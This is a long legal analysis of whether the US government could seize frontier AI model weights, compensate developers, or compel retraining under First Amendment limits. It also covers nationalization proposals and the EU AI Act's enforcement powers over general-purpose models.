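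Section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization* (section 2538 until 2022), applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president may then order "products or materials" that a company usually makes or could make, and may seize its plant if it refuses to supply them at a price the government considers reasonable. The word "products" fits software better than "articles" does. But the plant must be able to manufacture arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", and a judge would have to accept that training a model counts as manufacturing it. Here too, the government would be renting the plant and would not own its output.

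Section 82 of title 50, another wartime law, is broader in one respect. It defines a factory to include a building used for "any process", which might describe a data center. According to the text on FindLaw, the president can requisition a factory whether or not the government has a contract with its owner, so the owner need not have refused anything. However, the section concerns ships, aircraft and war material, so a model that steers military drones would be much closer to its purpose than one that summarizes reports for analysts.

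None of these sections defines "time of war", and Congress has not declared war since 1942. Military courts interpreting the phrase in other laws treated the Korean War as a time of war, but during the Vietnam War they required a declaration before the military could try a civilian. A developer could therefore argue that undeclared fighting does not count as a time of war.

Past presidents have used seizure to change how a company was run. An appendix to Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, lists dozens of examples. In 1942 the government took over Brewster Aeronautical, a badly managed aircraft maker, installed new directors and officers, and returned the company about a month later. It also seized Lord Manufacturing, which had refused to sell to the Navy at the price the Navy had set, and Navy appointees ran the company for the rest of the war. The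 government cited wartime statutes for the Lord seizure but no statute for Brewster, so after *Youngstown* a president could not safely rely on the Brewster example.

### Networks, foreign threats and secret inventions

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) gives the president emergency powers to suspend communications regulations, close facilities, or let a government department use or control them. The president can use these powers over radio after proclaiming a national emergency, but over wires and cables only when there is a war or a threat of war. The Justice Department advised in 1941 that the radio power allowed the president to take over the country's radio stations.

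The radio provision mentions devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which describes almost every computer. But the power to close or control a device seems to reach only those that could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles, which excludes servers in a data center. The wire provision is more useful to the government because the Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services incidental to transmission. Officials could argue that this covers a data center's internet connections, and they might then be able to cut off a chatbot or take control of its network links. But weights transmit nothing by themselves, and control of a cable does not include a right to copy the files at the end of it.

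The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law at issue in the 2026 tariff ruling, addresses threats that come largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, the president may block, regulate or "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A government lawyer might argue that Anthropic's foreign investors, including the Singaporean state fund GIC, have an indirect interest in everything the company owns.

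The Act's separate confiscation power seriously weakens that argument. It allows the government to take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreign people, organizations or countries that helped to plan or carry out the attack. Congress would not have needed this narrower power if the general power to regulate transactions already covered confiscation. The Act also exempts much trade in information. A president could more plausibly use the Act to stop a developer from selling its model abroad than to seize a copy.

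The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has limited relevance to model weights because it depends on a patent application, and developers don't patent their weights. When someone applies for a patent, the government can order the applicant to keep the invention secret if publication would harm national security. These orders last for a year, officials can renew them, and several thousand are in force. The applicant can claim compensation for the secrecy and for any government use of the invention. An order could keep a training method described in an application secret, but it couldn't make the developer hand over a model trained with that method.

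The government can condemn land under other laws, including the land beneath a data center. Condemnation would be slow, and the owner could move the weights elsewhere before losing the building. Under current law, a president has several ways to take temporary control of a developer's buildings or connections, especially in wartime, but no clear way to take the weights.

### What the Constitution requires the government to pay for

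The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. To claim compensation for copied weights, a developer must show that it had a property interest in them and that the government took that interest.

Model weights most likely qualify as property in the form of trade secrets. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that copyright does not protect weights because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them. Patents protect some inventions used in training, but not the weights themselves. A trade secret can be any valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and developers guard their weights closely.

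In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research data to register their products, and the agency used Monsanto's data when it considered competitors' applications. The Court held that this use could be a taking of data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It was not a taking of data submitted later, because companies could by then see from the law how the agency might use what they submitted.

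Because of that distinction, Congress could reduce the compensation the government owes by requiring developers to deposit their weights with an agency before releasing a model, and by stating in advance that the government may use the weights. A developer that released a model under those terms would have a weaker claim.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) might help the developer claim compensation. Federal rules required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. The Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as it must for land. It rejected the argument that giving up some raisins was a condition of being allowed to sell the rest, because selling raisins was not a special benefit like a license to sell dangerous pesticides. A government that wanted to avoid paying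 for a powerful AI model would argue that the model is more like pesticides than raisins, and it is unclear whether a court would agree.

Under section 1498 of title 28, the government may use a patented invention or copy a copyrighted work without permission. The owner can claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an injunction. If officials copied Claude's weights and the software that runs them, this section would probably cover the software. If Musser is right about copyright, it would not cover the weights, and Anthropic would have to claim compensation for them under the Fifth Amendment.

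When the government takes over a whole business, it may have to compensate the owner for more than the use of physical property. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years and kept most of its workers. The Army did not serve the laundry's civilian customers, who had to go elsewhere. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that fair rent for the building and machines was not enough if the Army had also taken the value of the company's relationships with its customers. Owners usually cannot recover for incidental business losses, but the ruling made an exception because the government had taken over the owner's business and left the owner none to run.

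The government must pay for seizing a company even if it leaves the managers in place. It left them in place when it seized the Pewee coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court still found a taking, and the government had to pay for an operating loss that its own orders had caused.

### Pricing a copied model

Suppose Congress has authorized the Department of War to copy the weights of Anthropic's best model. Anthropic keeps the original weights, and the Department uses its copy only on its own computers. In February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

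Anthropic would probably be able to prove a taking, even if the Department argued that it had taken nothing because Anthropic could still run and sell the same model. The Court in *Monsanto* described the right to exclude others as central to owning a trade secret, and Anthropic would have lost that right with respect to the government. But it would keep the advantage over competitors that the secret provides, so the compensation could be far less than it hoped for.

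According to Musser, there is much room for disagreement over what counts as a taking. A court may find a taking automatically if the government wipes out all of a property's economic value. Otherwise it usually weighs the loss in value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's act. Musser identifies only one case in which a court struck down an entire law for taking trade secrets, a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority disagreed on which test applied. Unlike publication, storing a copy of model weights in a secure military network does not destroy the trade secret.

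Courts normally set the price at what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller, measuring the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Anthropic's $380 billion valuation would be a poor starting point, because investors were also paying for its staff, customers, brand and future models. Its $200 million agreement with the Department would not establish the price either, because it did not include the weights or unrestricted use. Leading developers rarely sell copies of their best models, so each side would have to rely on experts.

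With invented figures, the calculation might go as follows. Anthropic expects the model to earn $8 billion in profit before a successor replaces it. The Department's copy reduces that profit by $300 million in lost government business. Anthropic's experts also say that the copy adds a 5 percent risk of a leak that would eliminate half of the remaining $7.7 billion, an expected loss of about $190 million. The total is roughly $490 million, or 0.13 percent of the company's valuation. A judge who thought the leak too speculative might award only the $300 million and leave Anthropic to sue again if a leak occurred.

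Anthropic would argue that its real loss was much larger, because investors would now know that the government could take the next model too. If that knowledge reduced the company's value by 10 percent, its shareholders would have lost $38 billion. Anthropic would cite *Kimball Laundry*, and the government would reply that it had left Anthropic's business running. The government has the stronger argument, because courts usually compensate owners for the property taken, not for the effect on their other property.

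The answer would change if the Department gave Anthropic's weights to a competitor to improve. The competitor could use them to win Anthropic's customers, a harm similar to the one Monsanto complained about. If the government permanently took over the whole company, it would owe the company's full market value on the day of the seizure.

### Why compensation may not stop a seizure

An owner usually gets compensation only after the government has taken the property. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block an authorized taking because the company could sue for payment afterwards, and the Court reaffirmed that approach in 2019. A developer that wants to keep its weights therefore has to show that no law authorizes the seizure, as the steel companies did. If a law does authorize it, the developer will probably be limited to suing for compensation.

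Justice Douglas thought the duty to pay would restrain presidents, because only Congress can raise revenue and so only Congress can approve a seizure that creates a debt. That check is weakened by the permanent fund Congress has set up to pay judgments against the United States. Once a court has ruled that a seizure was authorized and set the price, the government can generally pay without a new vote in Congress.

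Even a large award might not deter the government. $490 million would be a small part of the Department's budget, and the government might not have to pay it until years after the seizure. The Army took over the Kimball Laundry in 1942, and the Supreme Court did not rule on compensation until 1949. The Communications Act provides for faster payment. An owner who disputes the president's valuation receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more.

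Musser notes that in some emergencies the government does not have to pay. In 1952 the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose facilities in Manila the Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. That exception would not easily cover copied weights, because the Department would be taking a model to use it rather than to keep it from an enemy, and courts have long required payment for supplies and vessels that the military takes for its own use.

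Paying Anthropic for a copy of the weights would also not address every objection, because payment would not give the company any say over how the Department used them.

### Proposals for public ownership

Congress can avoid the problem in *Youngstown* by passing a law. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one that would give the federal government a large share of the leading AI companies. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) described a one-time 50 percent tax on the biggest firms' stock, which would go into a new sovereign wealth fund. The money could pay for dividends to the public, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

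The bill covers AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million, 杨 reported in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税* on a Chinese financial news site. It would give the government voting shares, equal representation on each company's board, and the ability to block decisions that harm the public. The government could then influence how a company trains its next model by voting, without using any of the seizure laws.

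If the government called its demand for half of a company's shares a tax, it could more easily avoid paying compensation, because courts rarely treat taxes as takings. Companies would probably answer that the demand is still a seizure. They could also argue that the Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population, which would be almost impossible here. The Supreme Court has not settled how that rule applies to modern taxes on wealth.

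In early June, President Trump suggested a less coercive approach, saying the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", but Anthropic was not taking part. The government does not need a seizure law to accept donated shares, though a company might be more willing to offer them to an administration that can label it a supply chain risk.

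Supporters and opponents of government control of AI companies do not divide strictly by party. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should not belong to a few very rich people. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds that people have called for political control of every major new technology, always citing safety, security or jobs. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for accepting government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

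Public ownership would leave open who should limit the government's own use of AI. If officials sat on a developer's board, the company would be less likely to refuse a request for mass surveillance. The public might gain more control over the industry but lose one of the few private checks on the government.

### Weights without the people who made them

A government with enough suitable computers could use a copy of the weights immediately, although it would have to retrain the model to remove its refusals. But the copy would quickly lose value. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who writes as a former technical employee of a frontier AI company, describes a scenario in which a model the government seizes falls behind the best commercial models within three months. Within a year, it may be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run at home. This would matter less for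 routine office work than for cyber operations, where a small advantage can be decisive.

To stay at the front, the government would need the company's research as well as its current model. It could copy some of that research, such as training data, code and records of past experiments. But according to jhallard's essay, much of the most valuable knowledge exists only in the heads of a small number of researchers, who know which experiments failed, which results to distrust and how the parts of a training system affect one another. Meta hired leading researchers away from its rivals with enormous pay packages but had still not caught up when the essay was written. A government that tried to reassemble a successful team by force would probably do worse.

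In the essay's scenario, employees first stop working late and document their decisions to protect themselves, so retraining the model takes twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers then resign, and others have to take over systems they do not fully understand. Investors and customers become nervous. By the time the government controls the company, competitors have overtaken it. This is a thought experiment by someone with an insider's sympathy for researchers, and a patriotic workforce might behave differently in a real war. But many of the people with the most valuable skills are rich and could easily find other jobs, so the threat of resignation is credible.

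Automation could weaken that threat. As models take over more of the programming and research, jhallard expects control to move from hundreds of researchers to a small group of executives. A government can replace executives or pressure them individually. It could also use a seized model to help develop the next one. On this view, a government that waited might be able to take over a leading developer without ruining it.

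The law currently gives the government little power to make a seized company's employees stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and courts have read it to bar the government from forcing people to keep working for a private employer. The seizure laws don't require employees to stay, and section 3816 keeps employment laws in force at a seized plant.

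Courts have sometimes stopped workers at a seized business from striking. The government took over the soft coal mines in 1946, and the miners' union called a walkout that November. A judge ordered the union to end the walkout and imposed heavy fines when it did not. The Supreme Court upheld the order but reduced the union's fine. A similar order might prevent the staff of a seized AI company from striking, but individual researchers could still resign.

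Officials could also offer researchers higher pay, or make it harder for foreign researchers to renew their visas if they left for a company the government did not favor. Congress could bring back the military draft, which the courts do not consider involuntary servitude. No one has been drafted since the 1970s, and conscripting people for their skill in training models would require a new law. Even then, it would be hard to tell a drafted researcher who made only a modest effort from one whose experiments had failed.

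## Whether forced retraining is compelled speech

A government that seized a model's weights would still need skilled people to train away the model's refusals, and it might order the developer to do that work. The developer would probably argue that the order violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

The 2026 Anthropic rulings do not settle whether forced retraining is compelled speech, since neither court was reviewing an order to retrain a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protected what the company had said about its restrictions, but expressly did not decide its broader claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. The D.C. Circuit treated the case as a dispute over a contract term.

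### Building the argument

The oldest part of the argument is that computer code can be speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a license first. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the program's source code was expression, because programmers read code to learn one another's ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, but two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech. One of them, the Second Circuit, added that a more lenient test applies when the government regulates what a program does rather than what it communicates.

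Apple argued in 2016 that writing software to help the FBI open an iPhone would make the company express a view about security that it rejected. The government replied that the code was functional and that nobody outside Apple would see it. The judge never ruled on the point.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because no person writes them and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. A developer has a stronger argument that the expression lies in the choices that go into training. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) offers some support. Florida and Texas had limited large social media platforms' ability to remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full reach, but the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards,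 much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices just to get its preferred mix of views.

Several justices questioned how far this protection extends to algorithms. The majority did not decide whether it covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether platform owners still make an expressive choice if they let an AI tool determine which posts are hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, noted that the people who build such systems may not understand why the systems make the decisions they do.

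The last step is the rule against compelled speech. The Court held in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) that public schools could not make children salute the flag, and in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on a license plate. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court applied the rule to a business. A Colorado designer wanted to sell wedding websites but not to make them for same-sex couples. The Court held that the state's antidiscrimination law could not force her to make those sites, because each would be an original work expressing a message.

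In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, written while he was a law student, Özden (2026) applies that decision to Claude. Anthropic's "constitution" for the model is about 30,000 words long and was written mainly by its in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to generate training examples and rank possible answers. Özden argues that employees express values when they write the constitution and when they decide how often the model should revise an answer, whether it refuses too much, and when to stop before it becomes preachy. He compares the weights to the website in Smith's case, since each is the finished work. He argues that an order to retrain would force Anthropic to write a different constitution and build a model around values it rejects.

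The compelled speech argument is stronger for Anthropic than it was for Apple, because Anthropic has published the values it wants its model to have, whereas Apple had to argue that a security feature expressed a message.

### Is training an editorial choice?

The parties in *303 Creative* had agreed that Smith's websites would be expressive, so the Court did not have to decide what makes a commercial product expressive. A court hearing a retraining case would have to decide that.

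In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson compare an AI developer to a newspaper publisher. A publisher shapes articles without writing them by hiring reporters and setting procedures, and a developer shapes a model's answers by choosing training data and correcting the model with human feedback. They admit that this argument may be too broad, since companies make many decisions that affect their speech, including whom to fire, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of those decisions. They find the argument more convincing when a few people carefully craft a model to reflect their own views, and cite a 2022 paper on Anthropic's constitutional method as an example.

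Volokh later pointed out, in the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech*, that evidence that companies slant their models toward an ideology may hurt customer relations but supports their claim that they are expressing something. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others, made the broadest claim, that the government cannot force a developer to remove technical safeguards, just as it cannot force a newspaper to print articles on a given subject.

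Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, is more skeptical. Much of the training that produces refusals relies on people rating a model's answers for helpfulness and harm. Salib accepts that a rating might express the rater's opinion of an idea, but thinks the rater is more like an assembly line worker who rejects a faulty brake shoe. If quality control were speech, companies could challenge many ordinary product rules under the First Amendment.

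Each comparison fits some kinds of training. Training a model to recognize vehicles in drone footage is close to checking brake shoes. Training it on when a person's privacy should outweigh an official's request is closer to editing, especially if the company has published its reasons. A court could reasonably protect only the second kind, so the result would depend on what the order required the developer to change.

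### Whose speech is a model's answer?

Most of the scholarly dispute concerns a model's outputs, which Salib argues are nobody's protected speech. The creator of a video game wants to convey a particular message, but the makers of a language model want it to be able to say almost anything. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which its engineers probably had nothing to say. In Salib's view, training a model in values does not make its outputs the developer's speech, just as a mother who teaches her child to be kind is not the one speaking when the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer". Salib also argues that the model has no speech rights of its own, since the U.S. Constitution does not protect even all human speakers, such as those in Belgium.

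Other skeptics propose a "speech certainty" test, under which a speaker must know what he said when he said it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they think the outputs of systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights, would fail this test.

The best-known ruling supports the skeptics only modestly. The mother of a teenage boy who died by suicide sued Character Technologies, blaming his conversations with one of its chatbots, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that on May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in central Florida refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects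 AI* (2026) describes her conclusion as "in the teeth of law and logic".

Conway said she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage". According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objected to her reliance on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) noted that the case settled, so no appeals court resolved the disagreement. In March 2026, a federal court in Los Angeles applied First Amendment scrutiny to claims by Elon Musk's xAI against California, according to FIRE's brief for Anthropic.

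Volokh and colleagues think it may not matter who is speaking, because users have a right to listen. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, whatever rights the foreign government has. If a state banned AI answers that criticized the government, its residents would lose arguments they might have found persuasive. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that hearing a sound does not make it speech, just as hearing a tree fall does not make the tree a speaker. Salib takes a middle position, arguing that listeners have a constitutional interest in AI outputs but that courts should protect it less strictly than they protect a speaker.

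Salib's argument works well against a developer that claims every answer as its own speech, but less well in defense of an order to retrain, because that order is directed at the developer's own work, before the new model has answered anyone. In the analogy with children, if a state ordered parents to teach their daughter that officials are always right, the parents would have a grievance of their own, even though her later remarks would not be their speech.

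Özden bases his case on training because, he argues, counting only outputs would let the government make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights, since Anthropic would no longer be running the model.

### Services, purchases and national security

The government could concede that some training is expressive and still argue that its order regulates a service. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a law that cut federal funding to universities that denied military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people. The Court ruled against them without dissent. It held that the law regulated what the schools did, that the notices they would have to send for recruiters were incidental, and that they remained free to criticize the policy. It also said Congress could have required access directly, without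 making it a condition of funding.

Dorf on Law makes a similar point about companies that object to how customers use their products. Declining to take part in something is not in itself speech, so Hobby Lobby, a retail chain that did not want its health insurance to cover some contraceptives, relied mainly on a religious freedom statute. But the essay makes an exception for a company required to create "bespoke expression", and a retrained model might fall within it. The law schools only had to let recruiters in, whereas retraining a model's values is more like rewriting what a school teaches.

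The government has wide freedom over what it buys. An agency that commissions a training manual can dictate the contents, and a writer who dislikes them can turn down the job. President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" is easiest to defend as a specification for the models that agencies use. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad, because the condition governed what they said outside the funded program. Requiring a developer to change the public version of its model in order to sell to the Army would raise the same problem.

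This freedom does little to justify an order under the Defense Production Act, because the developer could not refuse the order. Judge Lin made a similar distinction in the California case. Courts give officials more leeway over a contractor's speech when the officials are ending or refusing a contract, but she held that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond contracting decisions and were an exercise of sovereign power.

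If a court found that an order compelled speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Özden assumes that this test still applies, but he notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch did not say in his *303 Creative* opinion that the Court was applying it, and that Gorsuch treated the ban on compelled speech as closer to absolute.

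National security is a compelling interest. FIRE correctly cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that it does not lower the standard, but the government won that case. The Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to resolve disputes, and deferred to officials about the danger. In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, assuming that strict scrutiny applied. The Supreme Court affirmed the result the next month under a more lenient test.

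A developer would therefore do better to argue that the order is unnecessary than to dispute the government's interest. Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors would help Anthropic, because a department that can buy a suitable model elsewhere will struggle to show that it must force an unwilling company to train one. The argument would be much weaker if one developer were far ahead in something the military urgently needed, such as defending its networks.

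### The public model, a government version and the contract

An order to retrain the public model would be the hardest to defend. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" requiring every model in the country to support the administration's policies and discourage criticism of the government. The developer would have to build values it rejects into a product with its name on it, and millions of users would receive answers shaped by the state. Even a judge who accepted Salib's view of outputs could strike down such a law to protect listeners.

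**A separate government version** is a much closer case. Its users would be officials who knew what they had ordered, so few people would mistake its answers for the company's opinions. The argument from listeners' rights would mostly not apply, because the listener is the government. As in *FAIR*, the developer could still publicly disagree. *303 Creative* helps the developer, though, because it concerned being forced to create a work, and a wedding website also has a small audience. Anthropic would have a serious claim if courts protected training, but hardly any claim if they protected only outputs.

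Claude Gov would help both sides. The government would say that Anthropic already adjusts its model's values for paying customers, and Anthropic would say that deciding how far to adjust them is the choice it wants to protect.

The compelled speech claim is weakest against what the Department actually demanded, which was that Anthropic drop a contract term. According to Reason (2026), Anthropic asserted in its complaint that First Amendment protection "extends to its Usage Policy". The magazine also quoted law professor Jess Miers, who sees AI developers' work as a form of curation that courts already protect. Her description fits training better than it fits a contract clause. Legislatures override lease terms without compelling anyone to speak, even though a lease, like a usage policy, consists of words. Anthropic could have deleted the two prohibitions without retraining Claude or pretending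 to agree.

Özden assumed in March that the Pentagon would have been satisfied only if Anthropic rewrote its model's constitution. The California court later found that the Pentagon had demanded new contract language, which does not support his assumption. His argument would apply if the Pentagon had obtained that language, found that the model still refused some tasks, and then ordered Anthropic to retrain it to stop refusing them.

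### Threats and *NRA v. Vullo*

Officials may get what they want through pressure, without issuing an order. The main precedent on such pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to gun groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with such groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not use threats of government action to punish or suppress speech, even through a third party.

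Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Under this test, the meeting with Amodei easily counts as coercion. Hegseth set a deadline, named two laws he might use, and had authority to act under at least one of them.

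It is less clear that he was trying to suppress or compel speech. Lin cited *Vullo* to reject the government's argument that nothing expressive can be at stake in a contract negotiation. But *Vullo* does not make every threat in a negotiation unconstitutional. A threat meant to extract a contract term may be abusive in other ways without compelling speech. To prove that a threat meant to force retraining violated the *Vullo* rule, a developer would first have to show that training is expressive.

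A developer that wins its case may also receive no damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer could still ask a judge for an injunction.

### The cost to laws that require safeguards

If a developer established a right to choose its model's values, it could use that right to challenge a law requiring stricter safeguards. Salib wrote partly to prevent this. People can trick models into giving answers close to forbidden ones, so an effective law against helping with the nerve agent VX might also have to cover tear gas or rat poison. A law with that margin of safety would have difficulty surviving strict scrutiny.

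Özden thinks careful drafting would avoid much of the problem. He imagines that robot bodyguards, trained to defend their owners with deadly force, keep killing innocent people. A law against training robots to kill would regulate the content of training and face strict scrutiny. A law against robots killing people would let the manufacturer comply by adding a filter or a mechanical lock, and would be much easier to uphold. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, adds that legislatures may still punish outputs that the First Amendment does not protect, including some false statements.

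Özden also expects transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, to survive because they do not depend on what a model says. That may be too optimistic, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against parts of another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court regarded those reports as compelled speech, and FIRE's brief for Anthropic relies on the decision. An AI developer could cite it against a duty to publish its safety policies.

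Developers can use the same methods to train a model to refuse to help with surveillance or with nerve gas. If a court protected the surveillance refusal as an editorial choice, it would need a reason to let a legislature require the nerve gas refusal. The danger to life is a good reason, but under strict scrutiny the government would have to prove that danger for each law.

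## Regulators' orders to change, withdraw or delete a model

Some regulators can order a developer to make a model safer, take it off the market or delete it. They normally act to protect safety, privacy or consumers, and they don't need a war, an emergency or a criminal suspect to do so. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), has the widest of these powers.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

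The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. These duties apply to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, even one with no office there. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

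Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which set out procedural rules in July 2026, allows access to include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators may get as much access as the developer's employees have.

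The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties, such as those on documentation and copyright. It can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article attaches no further condition to a recall, even though that is the harshest of these measures. A court would probably add one, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

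If an evaluation found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the Commission could require the developer to reduce that risk. The developer might add a filter, retrain the model to refuse, or offer the model only to vetted laboratories. The article doesn't mention retraining, and a developer with an equally effective alternative could argue that an order to retrain was disproportionate.

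A recall would work well for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

Many cases may end without an order. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behavior.

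The Act does not cover AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes (Bird & Bird, *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*). A general-purpose model sold to the public remains subject to the Act even if an army also buys it. But a version like Claude Gov, which Anthropic built only for national security customers, would probably be exempt. If a European defense ministry persuaded a developer to remove the safeguards from such a version, the Commission could not use the Act to make the developer restore them.

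### Fines, hearings and court review

The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to withholding information and refusing access, although Christoph puts it at 1 percent for those two.

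Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the evidence, but only its outside lawyers and experts may normally see other companies' business secrets. For orders to change or withdraw a model, a recital on the documentation site Springlex refers to the procedural rights in EU product safety law. These rights generally include at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

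In urgent cases, the Commission's own procedural rules let it keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must see signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The articles on general-purpose models do not include this interim power, so a developer might argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

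The EU's courts can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not suspend a decision unless the court agrees, so a developer that challenged a withdrawal order might have to keep its model off the market during the case.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but did not change Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

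The European Commission had said it preferred to begin by holding technical talks with developers, but it soon moved to formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

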